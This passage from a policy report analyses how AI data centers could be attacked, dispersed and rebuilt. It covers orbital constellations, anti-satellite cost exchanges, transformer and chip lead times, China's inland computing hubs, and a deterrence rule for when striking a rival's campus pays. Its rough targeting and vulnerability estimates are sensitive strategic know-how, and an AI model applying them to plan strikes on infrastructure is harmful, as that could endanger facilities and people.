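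| Project | Satellites planned | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's Starmind | Up to 1,000,000 | First launch planned for 2027 |
| Starcloud | 88,000 | One demonstration satellite launched by May 2026 |
| Blue Origin's Project Sunrise | 51,600 | None launched by May 2026 |
| China's Three-Body Computing Constellation | 2,800 | 12 in operation by May 2026 |
| Google's Project Suncatcher | 81 in a published design | Two prototypes due by early 2027 |

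The Chinese satellites have run Alibaba's language model Qwen3, and Starcloud flew an H100 in November 2025, according to EvoDefence's *Orbital compute briefing* (2026). Google plans to launch two prototypes, according to Bisnow's *Nvidia Launches Line Of Processors For AI Data Centers In Space*. Google has also ordered a heavy-rocket launch from Blue Origin, a competitor in orbital computing (Jewett, 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*).

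SpaceX's project is the only one on the list whose planned computing capacity would be many times that of today's ground-based compute. The US Federal Communications Commission approved it on November 25, 2026, with lenient deadlines. SpaceX must launch one satellite by 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035 and the rest by 2040 (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*). Nvidia's computer for the satellites, Kyber Galaxy, links 72 GPUs (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*). *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives 2027 as the launch year.

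Each satellite would carry the equivalent of one rack. Schock (2026), in *Starmind AI1*, puts each satellite's peak solar power at 150 kilowatts, though this figure comes from a German consumer technology site and SpaceX may change the design. At that power, about 6,700 satellites would match a gigawatt campus. The first 100,000 would together generate up to 15 gigawatts, about as much as the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks on the ground use. In the filing for its stock market listing, SpaceX warned investors about "significant technical complexity and unproven technologies."

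#### Heat and launch costs

Space is cold, but a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. The amount it can shed depends on the area and temperature of its radiator:

heat radiated = 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × area × temperature⁴

An emissivity of 0.9 is typical of a good radiating surface. Schock gives the radiator's size as 110 square meters. If both sides radiate, the area is 220 square meters, and shedding 150 kilowatts requires a temperature of 340 kelvins, or 67°C, which is hot but tolerable for liquid-cooled chips. The real radiator would have to run somewhat hotter, since this calculation ignores the heat it absorbs from the sun and the Earth. Forethought also considers cooling manageable, although nobody has yet deployed radiators on this scale that are as light as its model assumes.

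Launch cost is a bigger obstacle. Forethought estimates that launches cost about $1,500 per kilogram today, and that an orbital data center would cost about as much as one on the ground if that fell to $100. In its model, a one-gigawatt data center on the electric grid costs $37.6 billion over five years. One in orbit costs $48.2 billion at $250 per kilogram and $35.0 billion at $100. The $100 case also assumes lighter equipment, which explains part of the difference.

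SpaceX would need to reuse both stages of its Starship rocket about ten times to reach that price. Each flight would then cost about $14 million and carry 150 tons, or $93 per kilogram. By early 2026 SpaceX had reused one booster but had not yet recovered an upper stage for reuse. Forethought expects orbital data centers to provide no meaningful share of the world's compute before 2030, though they could provide much or even most of the new capacity during the 2030s. That forecast assumes AI doesn't transform the economy first.

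Nobody would repair the satellites. If 9 percent of the remaining compute failed each year, as Forethought assumes, 62 percent would still work after five years (0.91⁵). The links between satellites are also much slower than the cables inside a campus, which would probably limit early systems to inference. In Google's published design, all 81 satellites fly within about a kilometer of a central point to speed up the links. Flying them that close together would carry some of the same risks as concentrating compute on one campus.

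#### Attacking satellites

A data center in orbit is easy to find. The Starmind satellites would be 70 to 75 meters across and fly at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometers, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). SpaceX could shift their orbits slightly, but only by using propellant, and an enemy's radars would soon find them again.

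In 2007, China destroyed one of its own old weather satellites with a missile. That missile has since become an operational weapon against satellites in low orbits, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*. Better guidance made such weapons possible, just as it made missile silos vulnerable. FPRI (2026), an American foreign policy institute, describes how smaller electronics and improved accuracy gave the Soviet Union a path toward anti-satellite weapons that didn't need nuclear warheads.

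However, an attacker who shot down a large constellation one satellite at a time would probably spend more than the defender lost. Orbit is the only one of the four places where that is likely. At $35 billion per gigawatt, each 150-kilowatt satellite would cost about $5.3 million. If an interceptor cost $10 million, which is probably low, the attacker would spend $1.90 for every dollar of damage. Destroying the whole gigawatt would cost $67 billion and take 6,700 interceptors, far more than any country is likely to have.

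An attacker would therefore look for ways to affect many satellites at once, such as hacking the software that controls them or setting off a nuclear explosion in space. An American nuclear test in 1962 damaged several satellites, some of which failed over the following months. Debris is a danger even without an attack. Shi and Christensen point out that small risks add up in very large constellations. A standard that allows each satellite a 1-in-1,000 risk of collision would permit about 1,000 collisions among a million satellites.

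The debris might also discourage an attack. China's planned constellation would use some of the same altitudes and dawn-dusk orbits as the American ones, so wreckage could destroy Chinese satellites too. A country with few satellites would have much less reason to hold back. Anyone could still use attacks that leave no debris, such as jamming.

NSDPI (2026), an institute at the University of Virginia, sees orbital data centers as a source of resilience, though at a higher cost in the near term. It also notes that China is making its constellation part of a broader military and intelligence strategy. Javed, writing for the Lowy Institute, worries more that orbital data centers would become valuable targets in a place where armed forces already compete. Both are probably right. A satellite could keep answering requests after missiles had destroyed every campus in a region, but its military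 value would give an enemy a reason to attack it early.

### What could move today

Stored weights are the easiest thing to move, because a courier can carry them. A developer that already keeps copies on several continents gains little by keeping another in motion, except some protection against an enemy who has found all the fixed copies.

Small models can run on mobile hardware. A model with 30 billion weights, at 2 bytes each, takes up 60 gigabytes and fits on a single H100. A container with 576 GPUs could run hundreds of copies, and a warship or command post could run several on a small server. These models are less capable than the best ones, but they can translate messages, sort images and search documents without a connection to a distant data center.

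A government could also keep a mobile reserve of the best models for command functions. Each container could run eight copies of the 2-trillion-weight model, so 3,000 copies would need 375 containers, which would cost about $14 billion by Epoch AI's rule of thumb. If an enemy found and destroyed a third of them, 2,000 copies could still run, which might be enough for the most urgent work. Most containers could stay switched off until a crisis, though they would need regular tests and new weights. They would also need time to leave their depots, as the Soviet Union's Topol trucks did.

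None of these systems could do frontier training. Matching the power of Colossus 2 would take about 1,250 containers, 25 large ships or 8,300 of SpaceX's planned satellites. Even if they synchronized only once every 500 steps, each unit training the 2-trillion-weight model would need a 13-gigabit link. Google's published experiments with such methods involved a handful of groups rather than a thousand. Containers could get fast enough links by parking next to fiber lines and substations, but they would then be nearly as easy to find as an ordinary campus, and a drone could get through their walls more easily.

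## How quickly could destroyed compute be rebuilt?

At today's lead times, replacing a destroyed gigawatt campus would probably take two to three years, and longer if a war cut off chips from Taiwan. An owner with chips in storage and a finished spare site could do it in about five months. An attacker would then gain much less by destroying the campus, though even a five-month delay might matter a lot in a close race.

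### What takes longest

An owner can order most of the parts at the same time, so the part with the longest lead time determines how quickly the compute can be rebuilt. The table gives recent American lead times.

| Part | Recent lead time | Would a damaged campus need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Building shell | 18 to 24 months | If fire or blast weakened the structure |
| New grid connection | About 4 years | Usually not, because it already has one |
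| Large transformers | 1 to 5 years | If the attack destroyed them |
| Switchgear, which routes power and isolates faults | 10 months on average in 2025, longer at some suppliers | If the attack destroyed it |
| Gas turbines | Several years | Only if the campus lost its own power plant |
| Cooling and optical parts | Few published figures | Probably |
| Chips and memory | Almost no spare supply | If fire or water ruined them |
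| Interior work, racks and networking | About 5 months | Yes |

The figures for the shell and the grid connection come from the trade magazine Electrical Contractor, which cites the property firm JLL for the four-year wait. Epoch AI finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, but it counts from the start of construction, while JLL counts from the developer's first request to the utility. Peacetime builds look faster than they are because companies order the parts that take longest to arrive well before they break ground. An owner whose campus was destroyed would keep its land and probably its right to draw power, but would not have replacement equipment already on order.

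Estimates of the wait for a new transformer vary widely. Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske's *Mind the gap* cites averages from the research firm Wood Mackenzie of 128 weeks for power transformers and 44 for switchgear in the second quarter of 2025. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* also gives 128 weeks, probably from the same survey, but puts the biggest units at three to five years. pv magazine (2026) reports waits of up to four years. Rystad Energy is more optimistic in its *Grid Equipment Market Outlook*. It puts waits at more than 12 months for most units and more than 24 for the largest, and expects a lot of new factory capacity in 2026. The true shortage is hard to measure because some buyers place the same order with several suppliers.

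Raw materials are a smaller problem. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* estimates that a 100-megawatt data center needs about 2,700 tons of copper and warns that small shortages could delay construction by years. But at that rate a gigawatt campus would need 27,000 tons, less than 2 percent of annual US consumption, and a government could find that much in an emergency.

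Parts from China could be harder to replace. American companies buy optical transceivers, which connect servers to fiber-optic cables, and some liquid-cooling equipment from Chinese suppliers, according to the American Security Project. A war with China would presumably end those sales.

Labor would become a problem if several campuses needed rebuilding at once. About 3,000 people were working at Stargate Abilene in July 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The United States could probably find that many workers for one damaged campus, but ten campuses would compete for the same electricians.

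Chips and large transformers are therefore the likeliest to set the pace. Transformers matter most if the chips survive.

### The fastest builds on record

xAI, the company that is now SpaceXAI, reportedly built Colossus 1 in 122 days after others told it to expect two years. For Colossus 2, it bought a warehouse of a million square feet in March 2025 and had 200 megawatts running six months later, according to CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World*. Comparable clusters took around 15 months, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*.

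Reaching a full gigawatt takes longer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction. The range was based on forecasts because no AI data center had reached a gigawatt at the time, and the one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2.

xAI was fast largely because it didn't start from nothing. Besides the warehouse, it bought a former power plant just across the state line in Mississippi, where regulators let it run gas turbines for up to 12 months without a permit, as SemiAnalysis describes. Its record is good evidence of how quickly a company can fill an existing building with chips once it has power. It says much less about rebuilding a campus that has lost both.

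A wartime government could speed up a rebuild by waiving permits and giving the damaged campus equipment meant for unfinished ones. There might be many unfinished campuses, since the American Security Project cites an estimate that 60 percent of the data center capacity planned for 2027 was at a standstill in May 2026. But many of those projects may have stalled because they couldn't get the same equipment.

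War could also slow a rebuild, as it did for Amazon in the Gulf and for German workers at the Leuna fuel plant, which bombers attacked repeatedly. If a facility is rebuilt on the same spot, the attacker already knows where it is.

### Why replacement chips depend on Taiwan

Making an AI chip takes three main steps. A factory called a fab etches the processor onto a silicon wafer, a memory maker stacks fast memory chips, and a packaging plant joins the processor and memory into one unit. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processors for Nvidia and most of its rivals, and does much of the packaging.

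All three steps are short of capacity. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that TSMC could not meet demand for its most advanced processors or for CoWoS, its main packaging process for AI chips. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the packaging shortage was limiting customers' growth (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). TSMC plans to raise CoWoS capacity from about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026).

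Memory may be just as scarce. The head of SK Hynix, a South Korean memory maker, expects 2027 to be the industry's worst year ever for supply. Tom's Hardware's *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage* notes that the company profits from shortages, but TweakTown reports that the three big memory makers have already sold all their 2027 output, which supports the forecast.

In peacetime, a rich developer could get around these shortages by outbidding other customers. A war over Taiwan would make them much worse, because the island accounts for more than 90 percent of advanced chip production, according to Fortune (2025). Such a war is also one of the likelier reasons for China and the United States to attack each other's data centers, so the United States could lose campuses and the supply of replacement chips in the same month.

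TSMC's factories in Arizona provide only a partial alternative:

- The first makes chips one generation behind the 3-nanometer process. In July 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Arizona site met 7 percent of US chip demand, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s Arizona Fab Reportedly Meets Only 7% of U.S. Chip Demand* (2025).
- The second should start 3-nanometer production in the second half of 2027, according to Focus Taiwan.
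- The third should receive its equipment from September 2027, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*.

Even wafers made in Arizona have gone to Taiwan for packaging, according to TweakTown's *TSMC Arizona chips being flown back to TSMC in Taiwan*. Dataquest's *TSMC reportedly fast-tracks US packaging plants for 2H26 construction, 2028 production* says TSMC's American packaging plants should open in 2028. Intel has a competing process that could take some of the work sooner.

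Building new fabs after a war began would take too long to help. Wei said that developing a chip technology, preparing the factories and reaching high volume takes more than five years. Copying an existing process should be faster, but TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020 and in July 2026 was still increasing production at the first fab.

### What a reserve could save

Suppose a developer has five equal campuses of one gigawatt each and an attack destroys one, or 20 percent of its compute. Epoch AI assumes that a data center starts operating about 150 days after builders finish the roof, so installation takes about five months. The rebuild time is then

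rebuild time = the longer of the wait for a site and the wait for chips + 5 months

Rebuilding a site takes 29 months if the owner has to wait the average time for transformers, or 19 months if the owner already has spares. The table compares two assumed cases for the chips, one in which they take a year to arrive and one in which a war in Taiwan delays them for three years. Losses are in capacity-months, the share of compute missing added up over time.

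| What the owner has ready | Loss if chips take 1 year | Loss if chips take 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| Spare transformers | 4.8 | 8.2 |
| A finished site without chips | 3.4 | 8.2 |
| Chips without a site | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| A finished site and chips | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the developer has nothing ready and chips are a year away, for example, the rebuild takes 29 + 5 = 34 months, and the loss is 0.2 × 34 = 6.8 capacity-months. If it has both a site and chips ready, the rebuild takes five months and the loss is 1.0 capacity-months. To limit the loss to 1.0 by dispersal alone, the developer would have to spread its compute over 34 sites instead of five.

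Spare transformers are the best bargain if chips are available. A one-gigawatt campus draws about 1.4 gigawatts in total, which five large transformers could supply. At an assumed $10 million each, they would cost $50 million, about 0.1 percent of the price of the campus, and save two capacity-months. The spares would have to match the site's voltage, and the owner would also need switchgear and many smaller transformers. The Foreign Policy Research Institute wants the government to set up a strategic reserve of such equipment, which could also serve hospitals and cities.

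A chip reserve would be far more expensive. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that hardware made up $30 billion of the typical $44 billion cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity. At the same share, hardware would make up about $26 billion of the newer $38 billion estimate. The chips would also become outdated in storage. TSMC doesn't want customers to stockpile, and Wei said the company checks the progress of data centers to make sure its chips don't end up in inventory.

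A developer with that much money might do better to run a sixth campus. The developer would still have five campuses immediately after the attack, and before the attack it would get an extra 2.4 capacity-months of work every year. Storing the chips makes sense only if the attacker could destroy the sixth campus too but could not find or reach the stored chips.

Spare chips could be dispersed or sheltered because they need no power or cooling in storage. At 130 kilowatts per rack, a gigawatt of computing fills about 7,700 racks. Each takes up half a square meter of floor, so without aisles they would fit on less than an acre. An owner could divide them among ordinary warehouses or put them in a mine, neither of which is practical for a working campus of that size.

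A cheaper version would use chips that owners have replaced with newer ones. These would do less work for the same power but might be good enough for urgent inference. The finished site could also cost less than it seems, since companies build campuses in stages and often have a building nearly ready for chips. A government could keep a list of these buildings and decide beforehand who would get them.

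### Priority orders and borrowed capacity

Even without reserves, a government could still require suppliers to fill a damaged campus's orders first. The main American law for this is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Title I lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize certain contracts, as the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* explains. Agencies give urgent orders a priority rating, and suppliers must fill them before lower-rated or unrated ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*.

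The government has begun to use the Defense Production Act for electrical equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* describes a March 2026 order that let the Department of Energy use Title I of the act for energy needs. In April, the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026) allowed federal spending to expand the supply of grid equipment. A House bill, H.R. 5927, would extend the act's powers to designated AI infrastructure projects.

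Priority orders change who gets a transformer first but don't increase the supply. Only two American plants make the large units, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, and a single American company makes the special steel for their cores, according to Foley & Lardner. The act also can't compel factories in Taiwan or South Korea.

Most of the government's powers under the Defense Production Act (DPA) lapsed for a time in late 2025 and were due to expire again on September 30, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would extend them for five years but might limit the use of Title I. If an attack came during a lapse, the government would have to wait for Congress to renew these powers before using them.

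Borrowing compute from other users would be the fastest remedy, since the chips are already running. But the American Security Project puts spare data center capacity at about 1 percent, so the government would have to displace paying customers. Its power to seize property under the Defense Production Act expired in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. It could instead try to use Title I of the act to make cloud companies prioritize its contracts, though they might challenge that in court.

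Priority orders and borrowing would not reduce the national loss much, because they mostly move equipment and chips from one owner to another. But they can allow the most important work to continue.

### When a few months are enough

Rebuilding is a poor defense against an attacker that wants only a short delay. Even a well-prepared owner needs five months to rebuild. The record size for a single site has doubled every seven months, and an attacker whose largest site kept growing at that pace would expand it by about 64 percent in those five months. If the two sides had been level before the attack, the attacker would be ahead when the new campus opened, and might use that lead to develop its next models faster.

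The attacker couldn't be sure of this result. The developer in the example could move its most important training run to one of its four remaining campuses within days if it had a recent checkpoint there, which might make the delay to that run much shorter than five months. An attacker would be risking a war for an advantage it couldn't measure beforehand, and a reserve makes that advantage smaller.

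But the owner can use a one-gigawatt reserve of chips only once before refilling it, which takes at least a year, or three years if Taiwan's factories have stopped. If an attacker struck again six months later, the owner would have no chips in storage.

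## Does moving compute to China's interior make it harder to attack?

Moving data centers inland protects them somewhat from ships, aircraft and slower missiles. But China's program for doing this also concentrates them in a few publicly announced clusters. The program's published aims are cheap power, land and regional development, and there is little evidence that fear of attack played a part. There is also little sign so far that China trains its best models in the west of the country.

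### Eight hubs and ten clusters

China approved the program, called East Data, West Computing, in February 2022. It planned eight national computing hubs containing ten data center clusters, according to the government website gov.cn. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) names the clusters. The distances below are approximate and measured in a straight line to the nearest coast.

| Hub | Clusters | Distance from the sea |
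|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | 250 to 350 km |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta; Wuhu | Under 100 km; 250 km |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan | 230 km |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu; Chongqing | 1,050 km; 900 km |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | 550 km |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | 550 km |
| Gansu | Qingyang | 950 km |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | 1,100 km |

Only the last four hubs were meant to take over work from the rest of the country. China Daily (2022) lists that work as background processing, offline analysis, and data storage and backup. The other four hubs would serve users who need quick responses, such as factories and hospitals.

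The central planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, set the technical rules in 2021 in its *Implementation Plan for the Computing Hub*. Data should take no more than about 20 milliseconds to travel one way between a cluster and its users, or 10 milliseconds for data centers inside cities. Data can travel through about 4,000 kilometers of fiber in 20 milliseconds, so even Zhongwei can meet the limit if the route is reasonably direct. The plan lists AI inference among the uses that need quick responses but doesn't mention AI training, which would suit the west better.

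Officials gave economic reasons for the program. Sun Wei of the planning commission said eastern data centers were running short of land and energy, while the west had plenty of renewable power. In *Unleashing Development Potential* (Yang and He 2022), a planner at the State Information Center, a government research body, said that filling idle data centers in central and western China was one of the program's starting points.

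### Capacity and idle racks

China has built many data centers, but it is hard to tell how much of their capacity is in the west. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts nationwide, compared with 56 in the United States. These totals include ordinary data centers as well as those for AI. Huanqiu's *Hurdles for East Data, West Computing* (2023) reports that about 80 percent of the data centers in use in 2023 were in or near big, prosperous cities. Li and Wang's *New Changes in Computing-Power Coordination*, a June 2026 study for the rating agency Dagong, still describes computing as concentrated in the east and green power as plentiful in the west.

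The government's main target would not by itself have moved compute inland. Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023) reports a goal of putting more than 60 percent of new computing power in the national hubs by the end of 2025. Half of those hubs serve the big population centers, so a new data center near Shanghai could count toward the goal.

Local figures probably overstate the west's computing power. Hanso lists 55 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second) in Guizhou in 2024, 50 in Qingyang and about 51 in Inner Mongolia. The full list totals 278 exaflops, more than the 268 the central government reported for the entire country that September, even though it leaves out the cities of Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Some local governments probably counted less precise calculations, which chips can do faster.

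Many of the western racks were also idle. A Beijing telecommunications association, cited by Hanso, found that customers were using only 34 to 41 percent of the racks in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters. Some local governments had built for the subsidies without looking for customers. Renting a private 1-gigabit-per-second line cost about 160,000 yuan a month, which could be three-quarters of a computing task's total cost. Customers used many of the centers mainly for storage, and analysts began to call the program "Eastern Data, Western Storage."

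Idle racks would be of limited use for rebuilding after an attack. Planned growth at the Qingyang cluster was measured in standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts. One modern rack of 72 GPUs draws as much power as 52 of these, so the owner would first need to replace much of the power and cooling equipment. The owner would also need chips, which China is short of because export restrictions limit its supply. Everlyn and colleagues find a shortage of AI capacity alongside the empty space. China's speed of construction would help more, since its builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt facility in less than a year.

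### Where Chinese developers train their models

Chinese developers rarely disclose where they train, so outsiders can't tell what share of frontier training happens in the west. Hanso credits the program with supporting both training and inference at DeepSeek. The evidence is a local notice that a DeepSeek model had been launched on the Wuhu cluster. This shows that the model runs at Wuhu, which is in the east, but not that it was trained there.

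Some training does take place farther inland. The carmaker XPeng began training its self-driving software in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, in 2022, a much smaller job than training a frontier language model. DeepSeek and Z.ai are now building very large data centers in the same city, according to China Money Network's *China's Shift to Western AI Data Centers Signals Tech Boom* (2026). If the companies use these centers for training, the west will matter much more to Chinese AI than it did in the program's first four years.

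Chinese companies also use a lot of compute abroad. Everlyn and colleagues expect the biggest ones to double their overseas leases between 2026 and 2029, to almost 4 gigawatts, on top of the hundreds of thousands of GPUs they rent from Western cloud companies. Moving data centers to Inner Mongolia doesn't protect this capacity. In a crisis, a foreign government could cut off much of it with a legal order.

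### Is protection from attack one of the aims?

When Chinese officials discuss the program's security, they nearly always mean reliable networks, control over technology and data protection. The security section of the 2021 plan covers those subjects and never mentions war. In November 2021 Xi Jinping called for "secure and controllable" digital infrastructure, a phrase that Opalinski (2026), in *« Données à l’Est, calcul à l’Ouest »*, traces through many later planning documents. The phrase is too general to show that Xi was thinking of missile attacks.

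The closest official statement came in 2024 from Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, which coordinates the program. Liu said that concentrating computing power created security challenges and that China had to guard against regional network failures, power cuts and "extreme situations," according to South China Morning Post's *China is spending billions on a national computing network*. "Extreme situations" could include war. But Liu was describing a risk that the program creates, which is nearly the opposite of calling it a defense.

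*Security and Development of High-Density Computing Power in China* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) lists supply chains, hardware, software, energy and cybersecurity as the main challenges for the dense computing that large models need, but not physical attack. A commentator did argue in the South China Morning Post's *How China's national computing network will be a game changer* that the program would strengthen China's military and national security, but this is one outsider's interpretation.

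This evidence is weak either way. A government that wanted to protect its compute from American missiles would have reasons not to say so. Still, cheap power and unwanted racks are enough to explain the program, and American companies are building in rural areas for similar reasons. Rival armed forces will respond to where the compute is, whatever the motive. Vogt and Kollars suggest in a Modern War Institute article that new data center hubs could change defense planning in the Indo-Pacific.

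### The Third Front, 1964 to about 1980

China has moved industry inland for protection before. In April 1964 the army's General Staff warned that 14 large cities held about 60 percent of the country's main civilian machine-building industry and 52 percent of its defense industry. China had fallen out with the Soviet Union, and that August the United States began bombing North Vietnam. Mao Zedong ordered a huge building campaign in the interior, called the Third Front because it lay behind the exposed coast and borders.

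The campaign cost about 200 billion yuan, roughly two-fifths of the state's capital investment in those years, and about 4 million people moved to work on it. They built steel mills, weapons factories, power plants and railways, many of them in remote valleys. Planners called for factories to be close to mountains, spread out and hidden, and put some workshops in caves. The American dispersal program of the 1950s mostly offered companies tax breaks, whereas the Chinese state could order factories to move.

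No attack came, so the Third Front's defenses were never tested. The campaign gave poor provinces railways and heavy industry, and the economists Jingting Fan and Ben Zou later found lasting benefits for the places that received factories. But in 1988 the economist Barry Naughton estimated that it had left China's industrial output 10 to 15 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. A government review in the 1980s covered 1,945 enterprises and research institutes. It judged 48 percent of them successful, 45 percent short of their potential and 7 percent so badly placed that they had serious problems.

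East Data, West Computing had also attracted about 200 billion yuan by mid-2024, but the economy had grown so much that this was less than half a percent of one year's fixed investment. The Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Chengdu-Chongqing hubs are in old Third Front territory. Most of Inner Mongolia was left out in the 1960s because it bordered a Soviet ally and would have been in the path of an invasion. A planner mainly worried about attack from the Pacific might consider it safer today, since a site's safety depends on who the enemy is.

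The General Staff's warning also stayed secret for decades, so a similar document about data centers could exist without being public. But the Third Front's factories were hidden and scattered as well as far inland, and most of the new data centers are neither hidden nor scattered.

### What distance buys

Distance helps most against weapons with limited range. An enemy ship with cruise missiles that can fly 1,600 kilometers can stay 1,500 kilometers offshore and still hit a data center 100 kilometers inland. To hit a data center 1,100 kilometers inland, about as far as Zhongwei, the ship has to come within 500 kilometers of the coast, where Chinese aircraft and antiship missiles are much more dangerous.

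The longer flight also gives the defender more time. At 880 kilometers an hour, the extra 1,000 kilometers takes a cruise missile 68 minutes. A hypersonic missile flying at 6,000 kilometers an hour covers it in 10. More warning doesn't allow anyone to move a data center, but it lets engineers save a checkpoint and gives air defenses more chances to shoot. If a missile has to pass four defended areas, each with a 30 percent chance of stopping it, the chance that it gets through is

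0.7⁴ = 24 percent

compared with 70 percent if there is only one such area. China would have to station defenses along the route to get this benefit, and the missile might fly around some of them.

Distance protects the Gui'an and Horinger clusters only about half as much as it protects Zhongwei. Horinger is somewhat better protected than the map suggests, because the nearest coast is on the Bohai, an almost enclosed sea that enemy ships could hardly enter in a war. Intercontinental missiles can reach every cluster.

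Distance also doesn't protect data centers against attacks launched from inside the country, or against hacking. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and used them against several air bases, one of them more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine.

### The cost of concentration

Chinese planners wanted large, efficient clusters. The 2021 plan allowed each of the four western hubs only one cluster at first. Gansu's provincial government (2022) then directed new large data centers to Qingyang and told other cities and counties not to offer data centers land or tax incentives. Such rules help prevent waste, but they also discourage dispersal.

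A rough comparison shows the trade-off. The expected loss from one attempted strike is

expected loss = chance of success × share of compute at the site

If an eastern site holds 5 percent of a country's compute and a strike has an 80 percent chance of destroying it, the expected loss is 4 percent of the total. Moving inland might cut that chance to 40 percent, but if the new site holds 10 percent of the country's compute, the expected loss is still 4 percent.

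A cluster is a district with many data centers, so a single missile could not destroy it. Shared power and communications are the bigger concern. Moving closer to wind and solar farms makes data centers less dependent on the long power lines that supply the coast, though they still need a local grid to balance the farms' changing output. But the move also lengthens their communications lines. Data from Qingyang travels west to Lanzhou and then southeast to Xi'an before reaching the east, according to Hanso. Losing that connection would cut eastern users off from Qingyang's data centers.

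The government also doesn't try to hide the compute. It published the names of the hubs in 2022, local officials advertise their clusters to investors, and campuses of this size are visible in satellite images. One partial exception is a Tencent data center in Gui'an, built in tunnels under a hill. Tencent described it as a backup site for disasters. The rock would protect the servers from many conventional weapons, but outside power and fiber would still be exposed.

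Smaller data centers elsewhere may be harder to find. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen 2026) reports that towns and counties across China are competing for them, sometimes at the expense of major cities. Published estimates of China's total capacity differ by a factor of 15, partly because many owners and tenants disclose little. But Everlyn and colleagues, working for a private research firm, still mapped more than 1,000 facilities, and an intelligence agency could presumably do better.

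## Does exposed compute invite a first strike or discourage a race?

Exposed compute gives a rival a reason to attack, but the threat of attack also gives the owner a reason not to race. Which effect is stronger depends mostly on how much the rival fears losing the race and how much it fears retaliation. In peacetime, a missile strike on an American or Chinese data-center campus would probably not be worth the risk, but deniable sabotage is more tempting. An owner can reduce that temptation at little risk by keeping reserves that allow it to rebuild quickly. Building a deep fortress could increase the temptation until the fortress is finished.

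### Why nuclear planners wanted weapons to survive

Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, studied American bomber bases and found that a surprise attack could destroy much of the force on the ground. In a 1959 article, "The Delicate Balance of Terror," he argued that deterrence depends only on the weapons that can survive an attack, receive their orders and get through the enemy's defenses. He was disagreeing with many Americans in the 1950s, who assumed that two countries with nuclear weapons would automatically deter each other.

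In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why vulnerable weapons are dangerous even if nobody wants a war. He imagined a homeowner with a gun who comes face to face with an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each might shoot for fear that the other will, and each knows that the other has the same fear. Two countries with vulnerable missiles are in a similar position. If their missiles could survive an attack, both could wait to find out whether an alarm was false.

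Schelling did not think that protecting everything would make the world safer. A country that could shield its cities from retaliation would have less to lose by starting a war, and its rival might want to act before the shield was ready. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 followed this logic. It strictly limited missile defenses, which left cities exposed, but let both sides harden silos and hide submarines.

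Much of the argument about AI compute is over whether this theory should treat a data center like a missile, in which case both sides are safer if it can survive an attack, or like a city, in which case both may be safer if it can't.

### When a strike pays

A rough rule captures the attacker's choice. A strike is attractive when

months of delay × value of each month > chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation

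The delay is how long the strike sets back the rival's AI program, and the value is what each month of delay is worth to the attacker.

In the earlier example, a developer lost one of five equal campuses, and with it between 1.0 and 6.8 capacity-months, depending on what it had in reserve. That loss is a rough guide to the delay. If the attacker values each month of delay at $50 billion and sees a 20 percent chance of retaliation that would cost it $1 trillion, the expected cost of retaliation is $200 billion. These figures are all assumptions.

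| What the victim has ready | Delay (months) | Value to the attacker | Result after expected retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finished site and chips | 1.0 | $50 billion | $150 billion loss |
| A finished site without chips | 3.4 | $170 billion | $30 billion loss |
| Spare transformers | 4.8 | $240 billion | $40 billion gain |
| Nothing | 6.8 | $340 billion | $140 billion gain |

The attacker breaks even at four months. Hardening and air defense also deter a strike by making the attacker doubt it will work. If the attack on the unprepared developer has a 50 percent chance of success, its expected value falls to $170 billion, and the attacker still risks retaliation.

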